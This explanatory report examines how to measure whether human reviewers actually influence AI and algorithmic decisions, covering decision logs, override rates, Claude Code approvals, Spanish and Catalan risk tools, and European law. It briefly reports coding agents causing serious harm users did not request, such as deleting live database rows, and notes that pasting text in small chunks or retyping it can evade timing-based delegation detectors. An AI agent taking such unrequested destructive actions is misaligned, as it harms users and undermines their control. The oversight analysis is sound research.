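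In real sessions, AI text arrived in larger pieces than people usually typed, averaging 68 characters against 36 for the writers' own bursts of typing. But the largest single burst was typically 242 characters in sessions with little or no AI use and 167 in sessions with more, so a large burst did not indicate ordinary AI assistance. In the simulated delegation, the largest burst was 1,477 characters.

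A classifier that used only timing and size identified nearly all of the simulated delegation. It mislabelled just one of the 1,447 real writing sessions and one of the 219 programming traces as delegation. It was much worse at telling ordinary AI use from work with little or no AI, scoring about 0.6 out of 1 at recognising the latter in both writing and programming.

The first result looks better in the simulation than it would in an office, because Davalos and Zhang built the delegated sessions around a sudden large block of text, which was also the signal that identified those sessions. Real people might paste in smaller chunks, which the classifier still caught 82.5 percent of the time, or retype the AI's text at a normal pace, which timing alone would miss. Honest people also sometimes paste in a template or a draft they wrote elsewhere, which could look like delegation.

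Many flags will also be false alarms if delegation is rare. A simpler rule, which flags any burst above 511 characters, caught 97 percent of the simulated delegation and wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of real sessions. If 100 of 10,000 real documents were delegated and these rates held, the rule would flag 97 delegated documents and 168 honest ones. Davalos and Zhang would therefore use a flag only to start a conversation.

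An approval queue needs a different kind of evidence. The benefits system drafts every letter, so each one arrives as a large block of text whatever the officer does. Her later actions are more informative but still ambiguous. In the writing sessions, about 93 percent of the AI's characters remained in the final text, while only 14 percent of accepted code suggestions remained intact. The writers may have been careless, or they may have picked good suggestions. Similarly, an officer may leave a letter unchanged because she studied it and found nothing wrong.

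### Attributing contributions in a conversation

Conversations leave a fuller record, because people state what they want. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, May 2026) uses that record to trace who shaped the goals in 638 real conversations with AI assistants. Its tool, CoTrace, breaks a goal into checkable requirements, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan. A language model then labels which earlier messages led to each requirement. A message that directly created or changed a requirement scores up to 5, while one that only prompted it scores 1 to 3. Adding up the scores gives the person's and the assistant's contributions.

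People did 75 to 89 percent of the goal shaping, and the AI did nearly all of the execution. The AI's share of the shaping rose as the goals became more specific. These percentages depend on the scoring scale and would change if a hint counted as much as an instruction.

To check for labelling mistakes, one of the researchers reviewed samples of more than 160 labels for each step and found 92 to 97 percent correct. Most of the mistakes in the influence labels credited the wrong side. The team then added random errors to as many as 30 percent of the labels and repeated the analysis 300 times at each error rate. Even at 30 percent, the AI's share of goal shaping changed by less than one percentage point, and its share of execution fell by five points. Three of the four main findings held in every run. The fourth, that the AI's indirect influence on users' requirements grows during a conversation,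 held in 86 percent of runs.

This is reassuring about averages over hundreds of conversations, where random mistakes largely cancel out, but less so about a single conversation or a labelling model that consistently errs in one direction. When Kim and colleagues replaced their usual model with a small one, Llama-3.1-8B, it found 2.7 times as many requirements and traced 77 percent of them to the assistant, compared with 37 percent for the usual model. A larger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the usual one much more closely. Anyone who uses such scores in a dispute about one person's work should at least run two capable models and check whether they agree.

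CoTrace can also miss what a reviewer does. One participant, who had asked the assistant for ideas and then chosen among them, complained that the tool gave no credit for "the cognitive work of choosing between the items". Choosing, or deciding that a proposal is good enough, is most of a reviewer's job. The tool can miss the AI's choices too, because it counts only stated requirements. Kim and colleagues found in simulations that assistants contributed to 43 percent of the requirements when they had to send a message before each action, and to 25 percent when they could act without one. An agent that acts without sending a message may still decide just as much.

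People can reach different conclusions from the same record, even a good one. After looking at the same CoTrace analysis of a student's work, one evaluator gave the student 0 and another kept the original mark of 100.

### One proposed set of indicators

Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective oversight, each with an indicator an organisation can measure. Some of these indicators can be measured directly from a good decision record, while others need a test or a different kind of document.

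| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | Where an agency would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted errors caught without AI help | A separate test |
| Time | Typical review time against the time available; length of the queue | Times in the decision record |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records | An audit of the record |
| Judgment before the recommendation | Share of decisions with a prior judgment; how often it differs from the system's | The decision record |
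| Vigilance | Catch rate over time; override rate against the system's error rate | Planted errors and audits |
| Independence | Reporting lines; conflicts of interest | Personnel records |
| Power to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in an exercise | Logs of drills |

Most of these indicators show whether a reviewer is in a position to have influence. The indicators for vigilance come closest to measuring the influence itself, but comparing override rates with error rates can mislead. If the system is wrong about 3 percent of refusals, an officer who overturns 3 percent of them at random has the expected override rate. Ghanem also argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing it. That is a fair conclusion over thousands of cases but not over a few dozen. If 1 percent of recommendations are wrong, there is a 60 percent chance that a set of 50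 contains no errors, and a perfect reviewer would then override nothing.

Ghanem proposes another measure that requires the log to record where each error came from. It divides the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that she misses. If she misses 60 percent of the system's errors and 40 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that she tends to miss what the system misses, perhaps because she has come to judge files by the signs it uses. But planted errors may be easier to spot, as they were in the airport data, which would also raise the ratio.

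### What European law and standards require

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs for high-risk systems, a category that includes systems used to decide who is eligible for public benefits.

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must help people to identify risks and major modifications, to monitor the system once it is on the market, and to monitor its operation in use.
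- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
- Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and also requires it to monitor how the system operates.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the one in the benefits office, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Some systems already on the market have a grace period, according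 to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The standards that would fill in the details are also unfinished. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European standards body (prEN 18229-1), went out for comment in May 2026, with publication forecast for May 2027. It builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which had just reached its final draft when Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, described the pair in June. By October, the only harmonised standard available for high-risk systems covered quality management. (Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists a European standard on human oversight as still under development.)

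None of the three articles requires enough logging to measure a reviewer's influence. Article 12 concerns how the system functions, and the draft European standard defines traceability under it as the ability to check from the logs that the system worked as the approved version should and within its intended purpose. A provider could log enough for that check without recording when the officer saw the recommendation or what she thought beforehand. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who check results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Articles 19 and 26 cover logs that the AI system generates, so they may not cover the officer opening the bank statement in the agency's separate filing software.

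The international standard comes closer to what is needed. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of it, gives a user override as an example of a loggable event and includes human oversight among the triggers for logging. But under the draft, organisations choose which events to log according to risk, so an agency that has never considered passive reviewers a risk has little reason to log the evidence that would reveal them.

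The six-month minimum is also too short for some measures. The appeal panel decided the invented claim eight months after the refusal, by which time the agency could have lawfully deleted the automatic logs. The draft European standard would call for keeping logs longer where harm is irreversible, until someone can identify the harm and its source. An agency that wants to learn from appeals could keep the record until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal is over.

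### Privacy and staff surveillance

A full decision record contains the claimant's finances and a minute-by-minute account of the officer's work. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their stated purpose, and the draft international standard also covers limiting what logs contain and removing identities. Most of the measures need little of this data. The agency has to know whether the officer opened the bank statement before or after she saw the recommendation, but it doesn't need her keystrokes or screenshots. Davalos and Zhang point out that their timing features work on snapshots up to 45 seconds apart and don't require storing the content. The agency could also ask for a first judgment on one claim in ten instead of all of them.

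Figures for a whole office are less intrusive than figures for each officer, and often more reliable. If an officer first disagreed with the system in 20 cases in a month and then switched to its answer in 12 of them, her reliance is 60 percent with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Ranking officers on one month of such figures would mostly reflect chance. However, an office average can hide one person who never opens a file, so the agency may need individual records for some purposes. It could restrict access to those records to an auditor who doesn't decide anyone's pay or promotion.

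Davalos and Zhang set four conditions for using timing logs with students that would also suit employees. People should know in advance what the software logs, and they should see the same timeline as the person assessing them. A flag should lead to a conversation instead of a verdict. Before anyone uses the flags, the organisation should check whether they are wrong more often for some groups, since typing patterns differ between, for example, people writing in their first and second languages. In a benefits office, an officer who dictates or reads on paper could look inattentive for similar reasons. Officers who know that somebody counts opened files may also start opening files they don't read.

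Logs of this kind tend to record junior staff in the most detail, because junior staff carry out most of the steps on screen. Recording who changed a cut-off or widened an agent's permissions involves far fewer events and almost no private information, yet one such change can affect more claims than an officer overrides in a year.

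## Override and approval records from systems in use

When organisations publish data on how people respond to an AI system's recommendations, they usually report only the share that reviewers accepted. The figures below come from a coding tool, police forces, prisons and employment offices. In most of them, reviewers accepted 95 percent or more of the recommendations. Rates this high could result from careful review or from no review at all.

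### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. A reader would therefore infer much less user influence over the agent from the prompts alone than from the plans alone.

Part of the gap probably comes from what users are asked to approve. A prompt may be for listing the files in a folder, which few people would refuse, while a plan covers a whole task and gives the user more to disagree with. Rejecting a plan may also be a request for a better version. If users kept rejecting plans at this rate until they were satisfied, 100 tasks would take about 164 plans, and all 100 tasks would still go ahead after 64 rejections. Anthropic gives no counts for either figure, and the two may not describe the same people, because developers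 who ask for plans may be more careful than those who don't.

The 97 percent approval rate also covers only the prompts that appeared. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If an agent tries to run 1,000 commands, a rule approves 800 of them, and the user rejects 3 percent of the other 200, the user stops six commands, or 0.6 percent of the total.

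Developers can stop a coding agent without rejecting an approval prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how developers supervise these agents, suggests testing whether developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review approval prompts less closely. If they do, a developer could approve every prompt and still have considerable influence by interrupting. Only 20 percent of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did, so most could not check this from their own records.

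Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans have used an automated check by default instead of manual approval, which is still available.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval with harm under the automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the automatically checked ones.

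Users chose which kind of review to use, so the automated check may not have caused the difference in these figures. Developers who work on a live database have more to lose, so they may keep manual approval. They would have more serious accidents even if both kinds of review were equally good. The people who chose the automated check may also have been more experienced with agents.

The comparison also leaves out every session that the safety system did not flag. Suppose the system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones. At Anthropic's rates, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the automatic ones would contain serious harm, so the automatic sessions would look slightly worse overall. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions of each kind its system flagged.

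Even a fair comparison would show only whether users do better or worse than the automated check. To measure how much harm users' approvals prevent, Anthropic would have to compare sessions with those approvals to sessions in which nothing checked the commands. It has such unchecked sessions but published no harm rate for them. The trial with 1,053 testers did not depend on users choosing a mode, but it measured whether people stopped a planted command, not how much harm occurred in real work.

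### How many mistakes a 3 percent override rate can catch

An approval rate of 97 percent does not prove that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a user's only job is to stop the dangerous ones, a perfect user would approve 99.9 percent. At a 97 percent approval rate, users would reject 3,000 of every 100,000 prompts, and those 3,000 could include all 100 dangerous prompts or none of them. If users rejected prompts at random, they would stop about three of the dangerous ones.

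The same override rate looks much worse when the system is often wrong. If an AI system errs in 10 percent of cases, a reviewer who overrides it in 3 percent leaves at least 70 percent of its errors uncorrected.

In general,

catch rate = override rate × share of overrides that correct a mistake / error rate.

An ordinary log supplies only the override rate. Anyone who also knows the system's error rate can calculate an upper limit on the catch rate, the share of the system's mistakes that overrides correct. The limit is the override rate divided by the error rate, which assumes that every override corrects a mistake. There is no useful lower limit at these rates, because every override could itself be a mistake.

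### Spain's police risk scores

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to estimate her risk of further violence. An officer fills in a form, and the system assigns a risk level that determines which protective measures the police must take. Officers can change the level, but reportedly accept it about 95 percent of the time.

The figure comes from a 2014 work by Zurita, cited in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by the system's team from about 2018. Officials again gave a figure of about 95 percent in a New York Times investigation, republished as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The officials may have had newer data or may have been repeating the old figure. The team had meanwhile redesigned the forms, so a rate from 2014 describes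 a different version of the system.

A low override rate can still involve many people. Spanish police made more than 7.1 million risk assessments between July 2007 and January 2025, according to the interior ministry's current protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). If officers had changed the risk level in 5 percent of them, they would have made about 356,000 changes.

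Officers could previously raise or lower VioGén's risk rating. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the system rated a woman's risk as low and officers lowered it to "not detected" without making further enquiries. The new protocol, which took effect on 30 June 2025, abolishes that lowest level and allows officers only to raise a rating. The system was still running under this protocol when the Ministerio del Interior compiled its *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025), with figures up to the end of October 2025.

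### Overrides in one direction

Under the Spanish rule, the override rate can fall even if officers' opinions stay the same. If officers think that two ratings in 100 are too low and three are too high, they would have overridden 5 percent under the old rule but can override only 2 percent now, because they can no longer lower the three they consider too high. An official who saw only the falling rate might wrongly conclude that officers had become less critical of the system.

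A rule that reviewers may only raise ratings limits which mistakes even the best reviewer can correct. If a tool gets ten ratings in 100 wrong, five too high and five too low, the reviewer can correct at most the five that are too low. There may still be good reasons for the rule, since someone given too little protection may be killed, while too much protection takes up police time.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* found a similar pattern in US federal supervision, where nearly all overrides raised the person's risk level. These overrides put many people, especially those convicted of sex offences, into the highest supervision categories without improving the tool's predictions. Officers may override upward because they get more blame for leaving a dangerous person at a low level than for supervising a harmless one too closely. Albright suggests a similar explanation for Kentucky's bail judges.

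Raising a rating also creates work. When a Spanish officer raises a woman's risk rating from medium to high, the next assessment is due within seven days instead of 30, and the police must take more protective measures. An officer in an overstretched unit may therefore accept a rating they think is slightly too low.

An officer can also change a rating without overriding it. Officers fill in the form themselves and may redo it as often as necessary until the file goes to the court, within a 72-hour limit. Only the last version enters the investigation record. If an officer replaces a "don't know" with a "no" and the rating falls from high to medium, the final record would show that she agreed with the rating. She may have learned something new, which is why the protocol allows revisions, or she may have wanted a lower rating. The agency would need to keep the earlier versions to find out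 how often revised answers change the rating.

### Catalonia's prison tool

RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prisons have used for about 15 years, rates an inmate's risk of outcomes such as reoffending or violence in prison as low, medium or high. The ratings inform decisions about temporary leave and parole. About 100 staff members, known as validators, check whether the rating fits the information their colleagues entered. *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* (AlgorithmWatch, about 2021) reports that a Catalan official estimated in an interview that the validators' result matches the algorithm's in at least 95 percent of cases.

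The article also quotes accuracy figures from 2014, which allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes overrides on that scale could correct. The tool gave a medium or high rating to 77 percent of the inmates who reoffended and 43 percent of those who didn't, and 82 percent of its medium and high ratings went to people who did not reoffend. These figures imply that of every 100 inmates, about 38 were rated medium or high and did not reoffend, and two or three were rated low and did. If all 40 or so of these ratings were mistakes, validators who changed five ratings in 100 could have corrected at most about an eighth of them.

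That is a harsh definition of a mistake, however. A medium rating doesn't mean that someone will reoffend, so it may be correct even if they don't. The same applies in Spain, where The Star reports that about 14 percent of women VioGén rated low risk later reported more harm. If "low" means a risk of about one in seven, all of those ratings could be right. An agency calculating a catch rate for a risk score first has to decide what counts as a wrong score. It could, for example, ask a panel of experts to rate a sample of files without seeing the system's answer.

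Euronews (2024) reports that in 2016 RisCanvi began to distinguish between kinds of reoffending, so the 2014 accuracy figures and the 2021 estimate are for different versions of the tool.

Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, reports that it tends to be more lenient than human experts. If the validators would also be stricter than the tool when working alone, their high agreement with it would suggest that some of them defer to it. But the validators may differ from those experts, and nobody has published whether their overrides are stricter or more lenient than the tool.

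An override rate also leaves out people the system has not assessed. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not yet done one or it had expired after six months. Validators therefore had no valid rating to correct in these cases. RisCanvi was still in use in February 2025, and the Catalan government planned to update it that year.

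### Reasons required only for disagreement

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. Staff could change a person's group but had to explain why, whereas they could accept the algorithm's choice without explanation. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that staff overrode just under 1 percent of results. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the rate below 4 percent.

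According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider each case in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. Requiring reasons only for disagreement makes both problems worse. Each override takes more work and leaves a signed explanation that a supervisor can criticise, whereas accepting a bad recommendation requires no explanation.

The low rate does not capture all of the staff's influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff sometimes chose the answers they entered to get a particular result. In many offices, staff treated the algorithm's choice as final, while in others they treated it as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, which examines the same system, attributes such oversight to a mixture of policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, not just to individual staff members' tendency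 to trust computers.

The labour ministry influenced the groups much more than the override rate suggests. It first set the formula to put 60 percent of people in the middle group, then raised the target to 70 percent. The ministry estimated that this change affected the classification of more than 10 percent of unemployed people.

The algorithm used by Sweden's employment service recommended that a jobseeker either search alone or join a programme, which could be job search assistance from a private firm or more intensive support. Caseworkers had to record a reason only if they departed from a recommendation of job search assistance. Rambjer's *Prediction versus Discretion* (2025) analyses 130,705 decisions made by 892 caseworkers in 2022 and reports 3,161 recorded departures.

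The 2.4 percent obtained by dividing one number by the other is not a reliable override rate. The 3,161 exclude cases where a caseworker put someone in a programme when the algorithm had recommended searching alone. The agency also did not store the final decision in a single field, so Rambjer inferred it, partly from whether the person started a programme within three months. Someone who was due to get intensive support but found a job first could therefore be counted as an override.

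Rambjer also tested one of the recorded reasons for letting people search alone, which was that the caseworker expected them to find work easily. These people did find work more often than randomly selected jobseekers would have, which suggests that the caseworkers could judge their prospects to some extent. Overall, however, caseworkers were worse than the algorithm at choosing the most employable people to search alone. Rambjer estimates that the employment rate among those who searched alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm's choices, and only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Rambjer thinks that many caseworkers had other aims, such as helping the people who would benefit most from a programme. The service updated the algorithm in April 2023 because it had performed poorly.

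*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements. If this makes every decision take longer, tired reviewers may start pasting in standard reasons. An organisation could instead stop requiring reasons for a few months. If overrides then rose from 3 to 8 percent and nothing else had changed, the requirement had probably been preventing about five overrides in every 100 cases.

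### The figures side by side

| System | Recommendation | Who can overrule it, and how | Overrides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, prompts | Run a command | The user, by rejecting it | 3% (published August 2026) | Available, but no longer the default on most plans |
| Claude Code, plans | Carry out a task in a certain way | The user, by rejecting the plan | 39% (published August 2026) | In use |
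| VioGén, Spain | Risk level for a woman who reported violence | Police officers; upwards only since June 2025 | About 5% (2014, repeated in 2024) | In use in October 2025 |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Risk level for an inmate | About 100 validators | 5% or less (an official's estimate, about 2021) | In use in February 2025 |
| Job-centre profiling, Poland | One of three groups | Job-centre staff, with a reason | Just under 1% (early statistics); below 4% (2022 study) | Ended in 2019 |
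| Jobseeker profiling, Sweden | Search alone or join a programme | Caseworkers; some changes needed a committee's approval | 3,161 recorded departures from one type of recommendation (2022 data) | Updated in April 2023 |

Override rates are a poor basis for ranking these reviewers, because the systems make mistakes at different rates and overrides have different consequences. A Claude Code user who rejects a plan may see a new one moments later, while a Spanish officer who raises a risk level commits colleagues to extra work for weeks.

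### What records can establish without an experiment

If a log contains the recommendation, the final decision and proof that the decision took effect, each override shows that the reviewer changed the result that automatically accepting the recommendation would have produced. One such override refutes the claim that reviewers never change anything.

Auditing the recommendations a reviewer accepted can supply the missing error rate. Suppose she overrides three recommendations in 100, and independent experts find that 7 percent of the ones she accepted were wrong. She missed about seven mistakes, so even if all three of her overrides were correct, she caught only about three mistakes in ten.

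Unlike a national average, records for each reviewer can also show how much depends on who reviews a case, provided that reviewers get similar cases. Sweden's booking system, for example, assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random. If one caseworker in such a system overrides 2 percent of recommendations and another overrides 20 percent, then, apart from chance variation, they would disagree on whether to override at least 18 percent of the same cases.

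A rule change with a known date also allows a before-and-after comparison. For forms that the system rated the same, the Spanish ministry could compare how often officers changed the rating before and after 30 June 2025. If they used to lower 3 percent of medium ratings and now lower none, the new rule has probably removed that part of their influence, unless they have started adjusting their answers on the form instead. The ministry could test for this by checking whether officers now revise more forms before submitting them, and whether those revisions lower the rating more often.

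None of these methods reveals how many agreements were deference. For that, an agency still needs withheld recommendations or first judgments.

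## Interviews, inspections and court cases

Polish job-centre staff rarely changed the group that the algorithm chose for a jobseeker. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A log doesn't show whether staff accepted the algorithm's choice because they agreed with it or because they were not allowed to change it. Finding out requires talking to staff, watching them work or reading their instructions.

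### Pressures behind an approval

Output targets can have the same effect as a ban. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records and often sent a debt notice when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, investigations found that many employees processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

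Suppose an employee has to issue 50 notices in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. She has nine minutes for each, so an hour spent on one doubtful case takes the time for six or seven others. She may know which notices look wrong and send them anyway. A lower target might change that, but more training would not.

Employees may also put their employer's interests first even without a target. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which combined interviews and workshops with field experiments on 1,400 professionals working on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system not designed to do so, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when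 nobody had stated those interests. The EDPS concludes that employees are reluctant to defy their organisation's goals. Another possible reason they didn't favour the fair recommendations is that people who see one recommendation at a time can't easily tell that a system is biased.

Some reviewers need a superior's consent to disagree with a tool. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. A tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The highest scores trigger an investigation by default, and only a supervisor can waive it.

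For a time, a technical fault made the tool display wrong scores for some calls. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. So the staff had not left the decision to the tool. The study can't show how many more recommendations they would have rejected if they hadn't needed approval.

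For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched a small group of the county's screeners and supervisors at work and interviewed them. The workers described organisational pressure over how they used the tool. They also said that it predicted what might happen over two years, while they were trying to judge whether a child was safe now. If a screener disagreed with the tool for this reason, a log would record an override, and an auditor might then check who was right about removal from the home, which the screener had not been trying to predict.

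Interviews are most useful alongside records. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of the county's decisions and interviewed the people who made them. If the tool had decided alone, the share of reports leading to an investigation would have differed by 20 percentage points between Black and white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The staff said they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's weaknesses.

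The smaller gap alone does not confirm their account. If staff had followed the tool in 45 percent of cases and flipped a coin in the rest, the gap would also have fallen from 20 points to 9. The interviews make a deliberate correction more plausible, but establishing one would take evidence about the quality of the individual overrides.

### Tools that staff quietly ignore

Angèle Christin found almost the opposite problem in American criminal courts. *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), which draws on observation and interviews in courts and newsrooms, describes "decoupling", a gap between the intended and actual effects of risk-assessment tools. Courts had adopted the tools to guide decisions, but legal professionals limited their effect by dragging their feet, manipulating the tools or openly criticising them.

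An agreement rate would not show whether a judge had ignored a tool. When the Dane County judge did not see the tool's recommendations, the judge's decisions still matched about 70 percent of them, so a judge who ignores the tool could easily have the same rate. A courtroom observer might detect this by noticing that nobody mentions the score.

*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) draws on fieldwork in a large city police department and a midsized criminal court. Staff in both places resisted predictive systems, partly because they feared that managers would use the systems for surveillance. Some obscured the data that the systems relied on. Brayne and Christin argue that predictive systems moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation instead of removing it. Official descriptions of who decides may therefore be wrong, because staff may ignore a tool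 they are supposed to use or be unable to reject output they are supposed to review.

Testimony can be unreliable because people may not know what influenced them, like the 50 analysts who repeated an AI agent's arguments as their own. An employee whose job description requires her to use her own judgment may also tell an interviewer that she always does, or she may blame the tool for a decision that made her unpopular. Observation avoids some of these problems, but people may work more carefully when a researcher is sitting beside them, and most observational studies cover only one or two workplaces.

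An organisation can check some of what it hears against its records. For example, if staff say a manager forbids overrides, the organisation can see whether overrides rise when that manager leaves.

### Legal tests of human involvement

Some legal rights depend on whether a person influenced a decision, so courts and regulators need to know whether one did. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a benefits officer's signature on a refusal counts as real involvement, the restriction does not apply to that refusal.

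European data protection authorities' guidelines, revised in 2018, describe what counts as human involvement in a decision. The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automated results and has no actual influence on them, the decisions still count as solely automated. An inspector following the guidelines would examine the reviewer's powers, skills and information, and what she does in practice, but would have no minimum override rate to apply.

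**Scores that others rely on.** In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to a company that had not taken the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that somebody will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could say that the bank had decided, while the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

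The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan. This evidence concerned outcomes, and nobody had to prove that loan officers lacked the authority to approve a loan.

A pattern of refusals is only limited evidence that a credit score influenced a bank's decisions, because the bank might have refused many of the same applicants without it. The European court did not have to estimate how many, because it accepted the German court's finding that lenders relied on the score.

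Dutch judges disagreed about the human review Uber used before deactivating drivers' accounts. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had gone to court to learn how automated systems had treated them, and some had lost their Uber accounts over suspected fraud. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation that a specialist team investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account. It therefore found that the deactivations were not solely automated. The court ruled against Ola on one point because the company's system deducted money from drivers' earnings without human involvement.

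In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion about the Uber deactivations before it, finding the human role not much more than symbolic. Uber had not adequately explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before deciding. The lower court had relied on the procedure Uber described, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what the two employees contributed. An organisation that records only who made a decision and when would have trouble supplying that evidence.

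The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision results from profiling. The Act also lets ministers specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful. A process could then qualify as having meaningful human involvement because it fits a category in the regulations, regardless of whether its reviewers change any decisions.

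The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that a routine sign-off is not enough. Reviewers should weigh the AI's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. An inspector would therefore look at reviewers' powers, skills and information, and at how they work.

**Time and working conditions.** The Dutch data protection authority put guidance on meaningful human intervention out for consultation in March 2025. The guidance covers the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance as well as the individual reviewer, and warns that time pressure and unclear interfaces may cause a review to have little effect. Inspectors can look for these problems by collecting evidence such as caseloads and screen designs, without knowing whether any particular decision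 was right.

**Oversight under the AI Act.** Article 14 of the AI Act, one of the postponed rules for high-risk systems, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires proof that an overseer has ever changed an outcome.

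Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires a different kind of involvement from Article 22. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person whose contribution is necessary to the decision, whereas Article 14 requires someone who can monitor and correct the system. A benefits agency could satisfy Article 22 but not Article 14 if its officers read every file before signing a refusal but had no way to stop the system when it malfunctioned.

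### When the legal conditions are not enough

A reviewer can meet several of these conditions and still change very little. The EDPS paper lists 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight, several of which concern things inspectors look for. It does not offer a legal interpretation, but its examples help explain why an inspector may learn little from a job description or a training certificate.

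In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. An inspector could discover this by reading the group's terms of reference. It is harder to find out whether reviewers who do have the power feel able to use it. The EDPS warns that people may not override a system because they fear the consequences, especially if the system later proves right.

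Experience does not reliably protect reviewers from being misled by AI either. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced they were. This is evidence against treating a professional qualification as proof of independent judgment, although in practice a radiologist might also have earlier scans and the patient's history to consult.

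More information can even increase deference. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients, and they chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. An agency that gives its officers a simple explanation for every recommendation might therefore satisfy an inspector who asks what information they receive, while making the officers less likely to notice mistakes.

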